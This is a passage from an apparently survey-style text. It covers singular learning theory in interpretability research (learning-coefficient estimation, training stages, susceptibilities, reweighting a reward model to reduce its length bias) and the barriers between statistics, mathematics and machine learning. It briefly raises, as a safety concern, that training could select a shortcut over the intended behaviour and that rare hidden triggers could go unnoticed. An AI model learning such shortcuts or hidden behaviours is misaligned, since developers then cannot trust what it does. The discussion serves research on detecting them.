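The third example is a tiny network with two parameters that computes $y = w_2w_1x$. Suppose the right answer is always zero and $x^2$ averages 1. The average squared error is then $w_1^2w_2^2$, which is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross instead of a point. For weights between −1 and 1, the area with loss below $\varepsilon$ is $4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(1 + \tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon)$, which gives $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. The table compares these losses with $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, a regular loss with two parameters.

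| Loss | Length or area at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | At $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 0.20 | 0.020 | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | 0.63 | 0.20 | 1/4 |
| $w_1^2w_2^2$ | 1.32 | 0.22 | 1/2 |
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 |

Making the tolerance 100 times stricter shrinks the regular two-parameter region by a factor of 100, but the cross only by a factor of six. With a million examples, the free energy penalty is 13.8 for the regular loss and 4.3 for the cross.

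The balance between loss and penalty can make a Bayesian learner switch solutions abruptly. Suppose solution A's learning coefficient is 10 lower than solution B's, but B's loss is 0.01 lower. Ignoring the smaller terms, the learner favours A by about 19,000 to 1 after 8,000 examples, and B by about 2,700 to 1 after 10,000. Murfet's group looks for similar transitions in networks trained by gradient descent.

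### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

Mathematicians can calculate $\lambda$ exactly only for a few kinds of model. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, proposed estimating it near the particular solution that training has reached. They sample weights around that solution, $w^*$, from the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\Bigl(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Bigr)$$

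and compute

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\bigr) .$$

The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, is gradient descent with random noise added at every step. The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampler avoids high losses, and its theoretically recommended value is $1/\log n$. $\gamma$ controls how strongly the sampler is pulled back to $w^*$. If that pull is weak, each direction in which the loss rises as $w^2$ adds 1/2 to the estimate, each in which it rises as $w^4$ adds 1/4, and a flat direction adds nothing.

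The user has to tune several settings. If the steps are too small, the sampler doesn't spread out far enough and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, numerical errors make it too high or crash the run. The run has to continue until the loss stops rising, and the user should discard everything before that point. A small $\gamma$ can let the sampler wander off to a better solution, which may even make the estimate negative. A large $\gamma$ hides the shape of the loss. In a direction where the loss is $\tfrac12\mu w^2$, the contribution is really

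$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu+\gamma} ,$$

so when $\gamma = n\beta\mu$ an ordinary direction adds 1/4, exactly as a $w^4$ direction would without the pull.

Lau's group tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear functions, because Miki Aoyagi had derived a formula for their learning coefficients. They randomly generated more than 500 of these networks, each with between about 1,000 and 100 million parameters, and the estimates closely matched the formula. They had to retune the sampler for each range of sizes, and some runs still failed.

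Deep linear networks are a good test of the sampler, but they have exactly flat directions by construction, and a network trained on text may have few such directions. Few exact local learning coefficients are known for nonlinear networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) provides upper bounds even for networks with a single hidden layer, where an earlier formula could be far from the known values.

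Lau's group compared ways of training an image classifier, for which the true coefficient is unknown. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates and higher accuracy on new images. This held even among networks whose training loss had reached zero, so the estimate could distinguish between networks with the same training loss.

### Stages in small transformers

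Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient at many checkpoints of a language model with about three million parameters. The model had two attention layers and no MLPs, the kind in which Elhage's group had found induction heads. Hoogland and colleagues divided training into five stages, with a boundary wherever the curve of estimates briefly levelled off.

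In the first stage, the model learned which tokens tend to follow which. In the second it learned common phrases, in the third it formed previous-token heads, and in the fourth it formed induction heads. It then stabilised. A second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It first learned to make the best guess possible without using the examples, then learned to use them, and finally specialised in the kinds of problem common in its training data. Runs with other random seeds divided into similar stages. In the second transformer, simpler measures of the loss surface's curvature did not show the same boundaries between stages.

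A researcher with enough measures of behaviour to choose from can probably find one that changes during any stretch of training. The match with induction heads is more convincing, because other researchers had already described how these heads form, but it still doesn't show that the geometry causes the change. The version of the paper published in 2025 has a more cautious title, which replaces "Drives" with "and".

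### Attention heads that develop differently

A single local learning coefficient for the whole network can't show which part is changing. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) therefore let the sampler move one head's weights at a time and kept all other weights fixed. They used the same kind of two-layer model and plotted each head's coefficient during training.

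The curves started out similar and then separated. When an algorithm grouped them by shape, the groups matched the heads' functions, which the researchers had determined separately. In the second layer, heads with low coefficients tended to follow simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets. Heads with high coefficients had memorised more "multigrams", common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps. This is roughly the expected result if the coefficient measures how much information a head's weights contain.

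Wang and colleagues also changed the text on which they measured the loss. Two induction heads had nearly equal coefficients on ordinary training text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. They predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code, and tested the prediction with a standard intervention, ablating each head. The predictions that suffered most without that head involved more punctuation and syntax than those that suffered most without the other, which supported the hypothesis.

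The estimates also suggested a circuit nobody had described before, in which heads in the two layers cooperate to predict longer multigrams. Wang and colleagues caution that they don't know the true coefficients in a transformer, and they trust the order of the estimates more than their values.

### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility, in physics, measures how strongly a system responds to a small outside influence, such as how much a metal magnetises in a weak field. Garrett Baker and colleagues applied the idea to networks in *Structural Inference* (2025), with a small change in the training data as the influence. Suppose a fraction $h$ of the data comes from a new source, such as legal text. For any quantity $\phi$ that depends on the weights, the susceptibility is

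$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0} = -\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\phi,\ L_{\text{new}} - L\bigr) ,$$

where the angle brackets are an average over the sampled weights. An analyst can therefore predict the effect of new data without retraining. More legal text would favour nearby weights that predict legal text well, so if $\phi$ tends to be low for those weights, its average will fall.

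Baker's group studied individual attention heads by letting $\phi$ measure the loss as only one head's weights vary, then calculating that head's susceptibility to individual tokens in context. In a transformer with three million parameters, the pattern of susceptibilities separated induction heads from multigram heads.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extended this to Pythia-14M and sorted tokens into 510 clusters by the responses they produced across 32 components. For comparison, the study replaced the usual sampler with one that adds random noise to the trained weights and ignores the loss. This gave 288 clusters, and one direction explained 87% of the variance in the responses, compared with 71% with the usual sampler. The shape of the loss therefore affects the result, but a larger number of clusters isn't evidence that the extra ones are meaningful.

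### Reward models and other larger networks

Researchers have since applied these estimators to much larger networks. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) found that the learning coefficient tracked how far a model could be compressed, in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Levine reports that related methods have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a billion-parameter language model. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adapts the estimator to networks that learn from rewards.

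Murfet's group also uses susceptibilities in reverse, to choose training data that should produce a desired change. *Patterning* (2026) introduced the method on small transformers and artificial tasks. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied it to a reward model, a network that scores answers for use in training a chatbot. Reward models often favour long, heavily formatted answers. This one, built on Google's Gemma 2 9B, preferred the correct answer 87.6% of the time when it was longer or more formatted than the wrong one, but only 42.4% when it was plainer.

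The researchers calculated how each training example would affect the loss on each kind of test question. They then solved for example weights that should make the model worse on questions where the correct answer was fancier and better on those where it was plainer, and trained a new model on the reweighted data. Accuracy fell by 14.0 points on the first kind and rose by 14.2 points on the second, which shrank the gap between them from 45 points to 17. The new model was less biased but no better at judging content, since its accuracy fell by 1.5 points when the answers matched in style.

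The experiment used the same benchmark to set the target and measure the result, and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell by 1.4 points. A rival method that edits sparse autoencoder features without retraining has gained up to 13.2 points on the harder questions with a different reward model. Still, the example weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in the 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions, which suggests that these weights reflect something about the data. The experiment doesn't test the theory of singularities, because the covariance formula holds whatever the shape of the loss.

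### Doubts about the estimates at scale

Most of these papers share authors, so an independent test is valuable. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how Pythia-1B learns to close nested brackets. They first identified a circuit of 26 heads and MLPs using only interventions, then measured the loss surface around each of the model's 144 components at 154 checkpoints.

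Their main finding was that the standard sampler, with its usual settings, moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained solution. When the pull back toward the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected almost nothing except that pull.

Ji and colleagues therefore kept their samples within a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same. When they moved the weights by about 2.5% of their typical size, ordinary curvature predicted the average rise in loss to within 0.04%, which left almost nothing for the learning coefficient, meant as an improvement on curvature, to explain. The estimate of the coefficient also never levelled off. Over the highest range of settings, a 100-fold increase in the inverse temperature raised it about 16-fold, because the model had directions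 of every degree of steepness and the sampler kept detecting shallower ones.

The learning coefficient is defined in the limit of vanishingly small tolerance, which a real network may never get close to. For the loss $w^4 + 10^{-6}w^2$, the true coefficient is 1/2, but the volume shrinks as if it were 1/4 until the tolerance reaches about $10^{-12}$. A tolerance that small would matter only with about a trillion examples. An estimate at a realistic tolerance can therefore usefully describe a network even if it differs from the coefficient in Watanabe's theorem.

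The comparison with interventions was more favourable. At the end of training, the rank correlation between a component's estimated coefficient and the effect of ablating it was 0.64. It fell to 0.16 on natural text containing brackets, though Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit for that text. Changes in a component's total curvature during training had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its ablation effect, but the correlation was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced the component's own ablation effect with the typical effect across the model. Curvature was therefore mostly following a model-wide trend, and would be a poor guide to when a particular circuit forms.

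*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids some of these problems by measuring the volume of weights that give nearly the same predictions. This volume is meaningful at any point in training, and estimating it takes far fewer samples.

### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

Watanabe's theorem describes a learner that averages over all possible weights, but gradient descent follows a single path and may never reach the region with the lowest free energy. Learning mechanics, a rival programme from Simon and colleagues, studies that path directly.

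Stages can appear without any Bayesian competition. Levine describes a result of Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli about deep linear networks. If the weights start small and suitably aligned with the data, a two-layer network learns each pattern independently. The strength $a$ of a pattern approaches its target $s$ according to

$$\tau\,\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a) .$$

If both start from 0.001, a pattern with a target of 1 is half learned after about $3.5\tau$ and one with a target of 0.5 after about $6.2\tau$. The loss falls in two steps, with a plateau between them, only because stronger patterns grow faster. Finding stages in a transformer's training is therefore not evidence that it follows Watanabe's theory.

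At such a plateau, the network is also near a saddle, from which the loss can still fall. The learning coefficient is defined only at a minimum, because at a saddle the settings with a loss no higher than the current one fill a nonzero volume. Levine lists finding the right definition for saddles as an open problem.

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on an analogy. They point to an experiment with small autoencoders in which Bayesian learning and gradient descent both jumped between ways of encoding the data, and the estimated coefficient jumped too. They also report that the estimates stay stable throughout training if the pull towards the current weights is strong enough. Ji's results suggest this defence fails for models with a billion parameters, though it may work for those with three million.

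### Simple for the network or simple in itself

In his 2023 essay *My criticism of singular learning theory*, the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse objected, among other things, that the theory can't explain why neural networks prefer simple functions. If "simple" means having a low learning coefficient, and a low coefficient means that the model favours the function, then the explanation is circular.

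Lau and colleagues, who include Murfet, concede the point and illustrate it with a model that has one parameter between 0 and 1:

$$f(x,w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8)\,f_2(x) .$$

Let $f_1$ be the identity function and $f_2$ a long table of random values. At $w = 1$ the model computes $f_1$, with a learning coefficient of 1/2. At $w = 0$ it computes $f_2$, with a learning coefficient of 1/16. If the mean squared difference between the two functions is 1, then 56% of all settings reproduce the random table to within a squared error of 0.0001, while 0.13% reproduce the identity function that closely. The model is therefore strongly biased towards the random table, even though most people would call it the more complicated function.

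Lau and colleagues reply that the example is contrived. A real network's weights act more like a program's source code than like a choice between ready-made functions, so a function that needs few precisely set weights may also have a short description. The researchers present this as a conjecture. The results on attention heads fit it, since the heads with simple rules had the lower coefficients, but those results come from one small architecture.

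Levine asks whether, for a small network that adds numbers modulo $p$, every exact solution with the lowest learning coefficient uses the single-frequency waves found in trained networks. Mathematicians could settle this question, but even a proof would leave the main safety question open. A shortcut that works on all the training data can have a lower coefficient than the behaviour the developers intended, and Bayesian learning would then eventually select the shortcut.

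## Barriers between machine learning and the other disciplines

Interpretability researchers took up singular learning theory more than a decade after Watanabe developed it, and statisticians had found the bias in centered kernel alignment (CKA) well before machine learning researchers adopted the measure. People who want the fields to share ideas faster blame slow journals, promotion rules, different standards of proof, separate vocabularies, and a lack of access and money. Some of these complaints are supported by figures, while others rely on the claims of researchers who are campaigning for change.

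### Conference deadlines and slow journals

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which have fixed deadlines and announce all decisions at once. NeurIPS, one of the largest, stopped taking submissions in mid-May 2025 and announced decisions about four months later. Statisticians publish mainly in journals, which take submissions at any time and set no fixed date for a decision.

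At the *Annals of Statistics*, the flagship journal of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, half of the 2024 submissions had a first decision within 90 days and three quarters within 161 days, according to the institute's annual reports (the collection opening with Qu's *Report from IMS Program Secretary Annie Qu*, 2025). The typical author therefore heard back sooner than NeurIPS authors did, but most of those decisions were rejections. By July 2025 the editors had accepted 67 of the year's 741 submissions, with 28 still in progress.

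Acceptance takes longer. A quarter of the authors who returned a revised paper waited more than 77 days for the next decision. If a paper were slow at both stages and its authors spent three months revising it, the whole process would take about eleven months. Interpretability researchers published the main criticisms of SAEs and the replies to them in about the same length of time in 2025.

The *Annals of Applied Statistics* was slower, with more than half of its 2024 submissions waiting over three months for a first decision and 21% waiting about six months or longer. Its new editor, Lexin Li, aims to reduce the number of long waits. The journal now has an area editor for machine learning and AI and is preparing a special issue on the subject.

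Delay matters less than it once did, because authors can post preprints. The bigger obstacle may be that some journals restrict work already published at conferences. Müller and Zhou (2025), the co-editors of the *Annals of Statistics*, encourage papers on AI but will still generally not consider extended versions of conference papers. A statistician with a new result on SAEs therefore has to choose between a conference, where interpretability researchers will notice it, and the journal her colleagues respect most.

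Other fields have found a way around this problem. The ACM Conference on Economics and Computation lets authors publish only an abstract and keep the full paper for a journal, and *Management Science* can fast-track accepted papers. *Making a Case for Research Collaboration Between Artificial Intelligence and Operations Research* (2025) recommends this as a model for operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics.

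Statisticians have some reason to distrust conference papers. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS had two committees independently review about a tenth of the submissions. *Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning* (2020) reports the conclusion that a second committee would reject most of the accepted papers (95% confidence interval 40 to 75%). The experiment measured whether reviewers agree, not whether the accepted papers are correct, but it still means that publication at a top conference is a noisy sign of quality.

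Machine learning also has journals. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* takes submissions all year round and makes its reviews public, so outsiders can check its speed. *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?* analysed 4,865 submissions and found a median of 45 days between the third review and the decision, against a stated target of 35. The median excludes the weeks reviewers spent writing, so it can't be compared with the 90 days at the *Annals*.

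Some statisticians now study how conferences review papers. *Rejoinder* (2026) continues a discussion of an experiment at ICML, another large conference, in which authors assessed their own submissions. It treats peer review as an estimation problem, with scores as noisy measurements of a paper's quality. It also suggests that statisticians experiment with selective proceedings for shorter papers at the border between AI and other fields.

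### What hiring and promotion committees count

Slow journals matter to young statisticians partly because a conference paper counts for less than a journal paper towards a permanent job. Almost all the evidence on this is testimony.

*"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI* (Donoho, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a transcript of a public discussion at the 2024 Joint Statistical Meetings, gives the fullest account of these barriers. Abel Rodriguez said that academic hiring strongly favours people who develop new methods, and that statisticians who do applied work struggle to get grants because they fit no existing category. Bhramar Mukherjee said that departments need to reconsider what counts as a strong contribution, since cleaning and labelling data is essential but earns little credit. A contributor to Amstat News (2024), the magazine of the American Statistical Association, asked departments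 to count publications in data-science journals and conferences as well as in statistical journals.

Researchers in other fields that overlap with machine learning describe the same problem. *Deep Graph Learning will stall without Network Science* (2025) discusses two groups that study networks of linked points, network scientists and deep-learning researchers. Network scientists publish in physics and interdisciplinary journals, while deep-learning researchers publish at a few conferences. Because tenure depends on the prestige of the venue, junior researchers have an incentive to stay within their own community.

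The agreement between fields makes the complaint that committees discount conference papers more believable, but everyone quoted here was arguing for change. Someone could test it by comparing where recently promoted statisticians had published with where those who were turned down had published. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether committees discount conference papers or candidates only believe they do, though the belief alone might be enough to keep people away.

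### Theorems, benchmarks and examples

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described two cultures of data analysis. In one, analysts assume that a particular kind of random process produced the data, estimate its parameters and draw conclusions from them. In the other, they treat the process as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts new data well. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture, and he thought this had kept them away from interesting problems.

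In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), David Donoho attributes the second culture's rapid progress to "frictionless reproducibility", in which researchers share data and code and compete on public challenges, so that anyone can build on a new result almost at once. But at a webinar summarised by the National Institute of Statistical Sciences, he said that benchmarks had shifted research from delivering insights to delivering "numbers that go up".

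At the 2024 discussion, the computer scientist Eric Xing argued that a proof is only one way to earn trust. He asked whether, after safely pouring a glass of water 100 times, he would also need to present the equations of fluid dynamics. A statistician could answer that 100 successes with no failures rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above about 3%. That is plenty of evidence about what usually happens, but very little about whether there is a hidden trigger that appears in one input in a million.

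Xing's argument is stronger as a claim about the order of work. Xihong Lin, a biostatistician, said at the same meeting that when she first saw ChatGPT, she assumed it must be overfitting because it had far more parameters than she thought the data could support. She compared its success with that of the Cox model, a standard method for analysing survival times, which researchers used for about ten years before anyone worked out its theory. Interpretability researchers may delay too long if they require a theorem before trying a method.

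Mechanistic interpretability has often relied on a third kind of evidence, the persuasive example, such as a feature that is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Neither of Breiman's cultures would accept such an example by itself, because it has no stated model and no test on new data. A statistician would also ask for a null model, and an engineer would ask for a benchmark.

The difference in standards is visible in journals' written policies. Müller and Zhou state that mathematical depth is welcome but not required. In their guidelines for associate editors, which appear in the same collection as Qu's report, they also instruct editors not to reject a paper for lacking mathematical depth, which suggests that some had been doing so.

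### Two communities that studied the same models

The best-documented barrier separates interpretability researchers from those in the most closely related fields. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how two separate communities came to study the internals of language models.

The older group grew out of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with text. Its members were publishing analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks by 2016. They started a workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and had their own track at the field's main conference by 2020. They used probes, studied attention heads and intervened on single neurons.

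Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his study of circuits in computer vision models from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's output. The difference was real in vision research, but when Olah and others moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021, researchers in that area were already pursuing similar goals with similar methods.

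Until the middle of 2023, most mechanistic interpretability work appeared on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the community opposed publishing because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI development. Many NLP researchers did not know this work existed, and newcomers to the field often learned the subject from guides whose reading lists started in 2021 or 2022.

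When mechanistic interpretability researchers began submitting to conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing old methods. Readers can check some of these complaints by comparing dates. Two groups applied activation patching to neural networks in 2020, but Nanda's popular 2022 guide credited the method to a 2022 paper. In 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers reported that many probes seemed to find more information in random embeddings than in trained ones. Heap's group published a similar warning about sparse autoencoders in 2025.

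Saphra and Wiegreffe contributed to the older literature themselves, and they sorted authors into communities by background and professional contacts, which leaves room for judgement. They also credit the newer mechanistic researchers with bringing energy, students and money to the whole field, and say the work on induction heads went beyond earlier studies by explaining how two heads act together. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, had given millions of dollars in grants.

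Accounts differ on whether the split persists. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that NLP researchers increasingly call their own work mechanistic, partly to join the discussion and partly because funding goes to work with that label. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) claims that academics have not widely adopted the term. It also reports the newcomers' defence that their detailed causal explanations gave a deeper understanding than earlier work had.

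Vocabulary also separates mathematicians and statisticians from machine learning. "Representation" means something else to a group theorist, and a "feature" is usually an input variable to a statistician. *Deep Graph Learning will stall without Network Science* describes neighbouring fields that use different words for the same concepts, so a search for one term misses work that uses the other. Statisticians, for example, know linear CKA as the RV coefficient.

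A shared name would not have been enough in that case, because researchers kept publishing uncorrected scores even after Kornblith's group added the correction to their own paper.

### Models, data and computing power

Anthropic's researchers can study Claude's internals, but university researchers have to use models whose weights are public, such as Pythia, Gemma and Llama. Park (2026) argues in *Automation Without Understanding* that societies are coming to depend on systems that a few private firms build and outsiders can barely examine. He proposes public institutions with their own access to models, data and experiments.

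Some methods require more than a model's final weights. The estimates in singular learning theory require the model's training data, and studying the stages of training requires checkpoints. Ji's group could follow the training of Pythia-1B because the model's developers had released its checkpoints, which few other developers do. Statisticians who want to study training therefore have few models to choose from, and most of these are older and weaker than those in commercial use.

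However, this barrier separates companies from universities, not one discipline from another. A professor of machine learning has no more right to inspect Claude's internals than a professor of statistics does. A statistician can also join a company, and the hiring figures suggest that many AI researchers have done so.

About 41% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2011 and about 42% stayed in academia, according to Stanford's AI Index, which uses a survey of North American computing departments. By 2022 the shares were 71% and 20%. The survey doesn't record whether graduates chose industry for the pay, the computers or the chance to work on the largest models. It covers AI graduates, and the pattern may differ for statisticians, though Rodriguez reported that many of his department's students now go to industry.

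Training affects who can make that move. Rodriguez said that statistics programmes do not regularly teach version control, basic software engineering or how to fetch data from online services. Mukherjee said that few departments offer courses on the mathematics behind AI, and that every student should at least learn what a transformer is. Dan Nettleton, another statistician on the panel, pointed out that doctoral programmes are unlikely to get longer. He proposed reducing what every statistician must know, so that different students can learn different things. These are the panellists' impressions, but a department could check most of them against its own course list.

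### Public funding for mathematics

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the country's academic research in mathematics and statistics. In 2025 the administration asked Congress to cut the foundation's budget by about 57%, to $3.9 billion. Park reports that funding for the mathematical and physical sciences would have fallen by about two thirds, and that analysts put the cut to mathematics alone above 70%. Congress rejected most of the proposed reduction, and the appropriation signed in January 2026 gave the foundation $8.75 billion, about 3% less than the year before.

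Park argues that the uncertainty did damage anyway. He cites an analysis in *Scientific American* which found that the government had taken back more than $14 million in grants promised to mathematics programmes. The American Mathematical Society, which does not normally fund research programmes, provided $1 million to keep some of them going. By June 2026, according to *Science*, the NSF was cutting hundreds of basic research programmes below the level Congress had intended. Insiders suspected that it wanted to free more than a billion dollars for an initiative to commercialise new technology, including quantum systems and scientific instruments that use AI.

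Universities have admitted fewer doctoral students. George Washington University accepted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half, and Chicago announced a 30% reduction.

The budget totals are public and easy to verify. The explanation for the cuts in June depends on unnamed insiders. The admissions figures come from press reports on a handful of universities, so they do not give a national rate. Park, a mathematician at the University of Sydney, wrote his essay to argue for more support for mathematics.

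Even if all the figures are right, they measure how many mathematicians there are, not how separate mathematicians are from machine learning. A shortage of public money could push some mathematicians towards AI, where private funders are still giving grants. It would also reduce the number who can afford to spend two years learning a new field. Park's best argument is about the supply of trained people. He points out that the researchers who decoded the network that adds modulo 113 could do so only because they recognised Fourier analysis in it.

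### What the disciplines did themselves

Mathematicians and statisticians are partly responsible for their distance from machine learning. In a footnote, Levine writes that mathematicians have marginalised their own field by treating computational complexity, cryptography, numerical analysis and mathematical statistics as parts of other fields. He credits the point to the mathematician Ravi Vakil and hopes his colleagues will not repeat the mistake with AI safety.

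He, Madigan and colleagues (2025) give a similar history of statistics in *Statistics at a Crossroads; Who is for the Challenge?* The field began in close contact with practical science, including agriculture and the study of evolution. Mathematics then made it possible to generalise methods that had proved useful. In the following decades, they write, statisticians organised themselves around that mathematics and paid less attention to practice, while people outside the field developed algorithms such as those Breiman had described.

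Donoho was blunter at the 2024 meeting. He endorsed nearly everything Xing had said and told the audience that statisticians were "in denial" about it. He also criticised departments that had added "data science" to their names as if the two subjects could be combined that easily.

None of these criticisms is backed by measurements, and senior statisticians have long complained about their field's emphasis on mathematics. But the criticisms come from insiders, who had little to gain from exaggerating their own field's faults. They also show that many statisticians want to change. *Statistics and AI* (Lin, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an online discussion in March 2024 that drew about 1,000 people on a Sunday and devoted one of its three sessions to changing how the field publishes.

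### Workshops, grants and university groups

Several organisations now try to bring the fields together. The most prominent recent event was *Foundations of Interpretability*, a workshop scheduled for 31 August to 4 September 2026 at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics in Los Angeles. Its organisers were Been Kim of Google DeepMind, the statistician Marina Meila, the mathematician Terence Tao, and Alexander Oldenziel of Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. In their announcement, they warn that an untrained model can produce explanations that look compelling but are uninformative.

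IPAM listed twelve speakers, including all four organisers. Eight came from universities, including Elias Bareinboim, who works on causal inference, and Christopher Potts and Ryan Cotterell, who both work on language, so the programme included the older NLP community as well as mathematicians. It is too early to expect papers from the programme. In the summer of 2025 the NSF suspended its grants to the University of California, Los Angeles, including IPAM's, until a court ordered the agency to restore them.

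Larger sums have gone to theory. In 2020 the NSF and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of basic science, gave two collaborations on the foundations of deep learning $10 million each over five years. Peter Bartlett led one from Berkeley and René Vidal the other from Johns Hopkins. In 2025 the Simons Foundation started another collaboration, led by Surya Ganguli, on the physics of learning and neural computation. These programmes mostly study how networks learn and why they do well on new data, so their results are more likely to help learning mechanics than the search for circuits.

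The UK government's AI Security Institute announced its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million in funding. The project offered grants of up to £1 million and invited proposals from fields including complexity theory, game theory and learning theory. By February 2026 it had £27 million, some of it from companies including OpenAI, and had selected about 60 projects in eight countries. The funding attracted researchers in many places, but it is too early to tell whether their projects will produce useful mathematics.

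Smaller organisations concentrate on introducing researchers from different fields to one another. Iliad, which promotes mathematical research on AI alignment, held its first conference in Berkeley in 2024 and its second in 2025. Oldenziel helped organise the first. Principles of Intelligence, an AI safety organisation that recruits from other sciences, held its second workshop on statistical physics and AI safety in April 2026. Jamie Simon presented learning mechanics there, and Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, spoke about where in a network a behaviour is located. Gaia Grosso, a particle physicist, described a method for finding rare signals in experimental data that might also detect abnormal internal states in language models.

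The April workshop showed some of the difficulty of working across disciplines. Many participants knew little about AI safety research, particularly the part published outside universities, and were seeing one another's work for the first time. Some talks covered only methods from physics, and others only their application to interpretability. Several sessions meant for discussion turned into seminars. Many participants said afterwards that they wanted to collaborate or change direction, but intentions stated at the end of a good week are weak evidence of what people will do. The number of joint papers two years later would be better evidence.

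Several of these efforts depend on the same people. Oldenziel helped organise both IPAM's workshop and Iliad's first conference. Dmitry Vaintrob, of Principles of Intelligence, spoke at its April workshop, was on IPAM's list of speakers and co-wrote Greenspan's proposal to borrow renormalisation. This overlap makes coordination easier, but a few departures could undo much of it.

University groups have produced more work that outsiders can assess. Demba Ba's CRISP Group at Harvard works on signal processing, high-dimensional statistics and time series, and applies the same methods to brains and artificial networks. Its members co-wrote the papers that introduced SpaDE and the matching-pursuit SAE, the second of which turned an old signal-processing algorithm into a new interpretability tool. The group belongs to several interdisciplinary institutes at Harvard and to an NSF institute for AI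 and physics. A student in such a group can learn both fields from the same supervisor, which isn't possible in a one-week workshop.

### Whether entry is already cheap

Arguably, most of these barriers no longer matter. The transformer that Nanda's group studied has fewer than 250,000 weights, and anyone with an ordinary graphics card can train a copy in under an hour. Gemma 2 2B takes up about five gigabytes and fits on a gaming computer. Google DeepMind gives away trained SAEs for larger models, so newcomers do not have to train their own. Jerpelea, working as a single author, carried out an experiment on hidden variables in natural-looking text.

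Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which started in 2021, as a key entry point for people without a background in machine learning. Levine chose his open problems to suit mathematicians who have never worked on AI safety, and some of the problems include a first calculation to try on a computer. Much of the work Maleki and colleagues want from statisticians, such as corrections for screening thousands of neurons, requires stored activations more than large machines.

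Mechanistic interpretability grew quickly because people could join by writing a blog post, without a degree in the subject or a journal's approval. Joining was easy partly because newcomers skipped the earlier literature. This openness probably contributed to the reinvention that NLP researchers complained about, since no reviewer was there to point out that a method already existed.

Academic credit is another barrier. A statistician can test a published circuit over a weekend, but spending a year on the subject is a risk when her department may not count the resulting conference paper. Someone with a permanent post can take that risk more easily than someone who is looking for one.

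The cost of studying a model rises steeply with its size. Llama 3.1 70B needs about 140 gigabytes for its weights alone, which requires several expensive data-centre processors. Results from small models may also not hold for larger ones. For example, the standard sampler for the learning coefficient failed in a model with a billion parameters. A statistician can recheck the results on Pythia-1B with modest equipment. No budget would let her repeat the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Anthropic has not released the weights.
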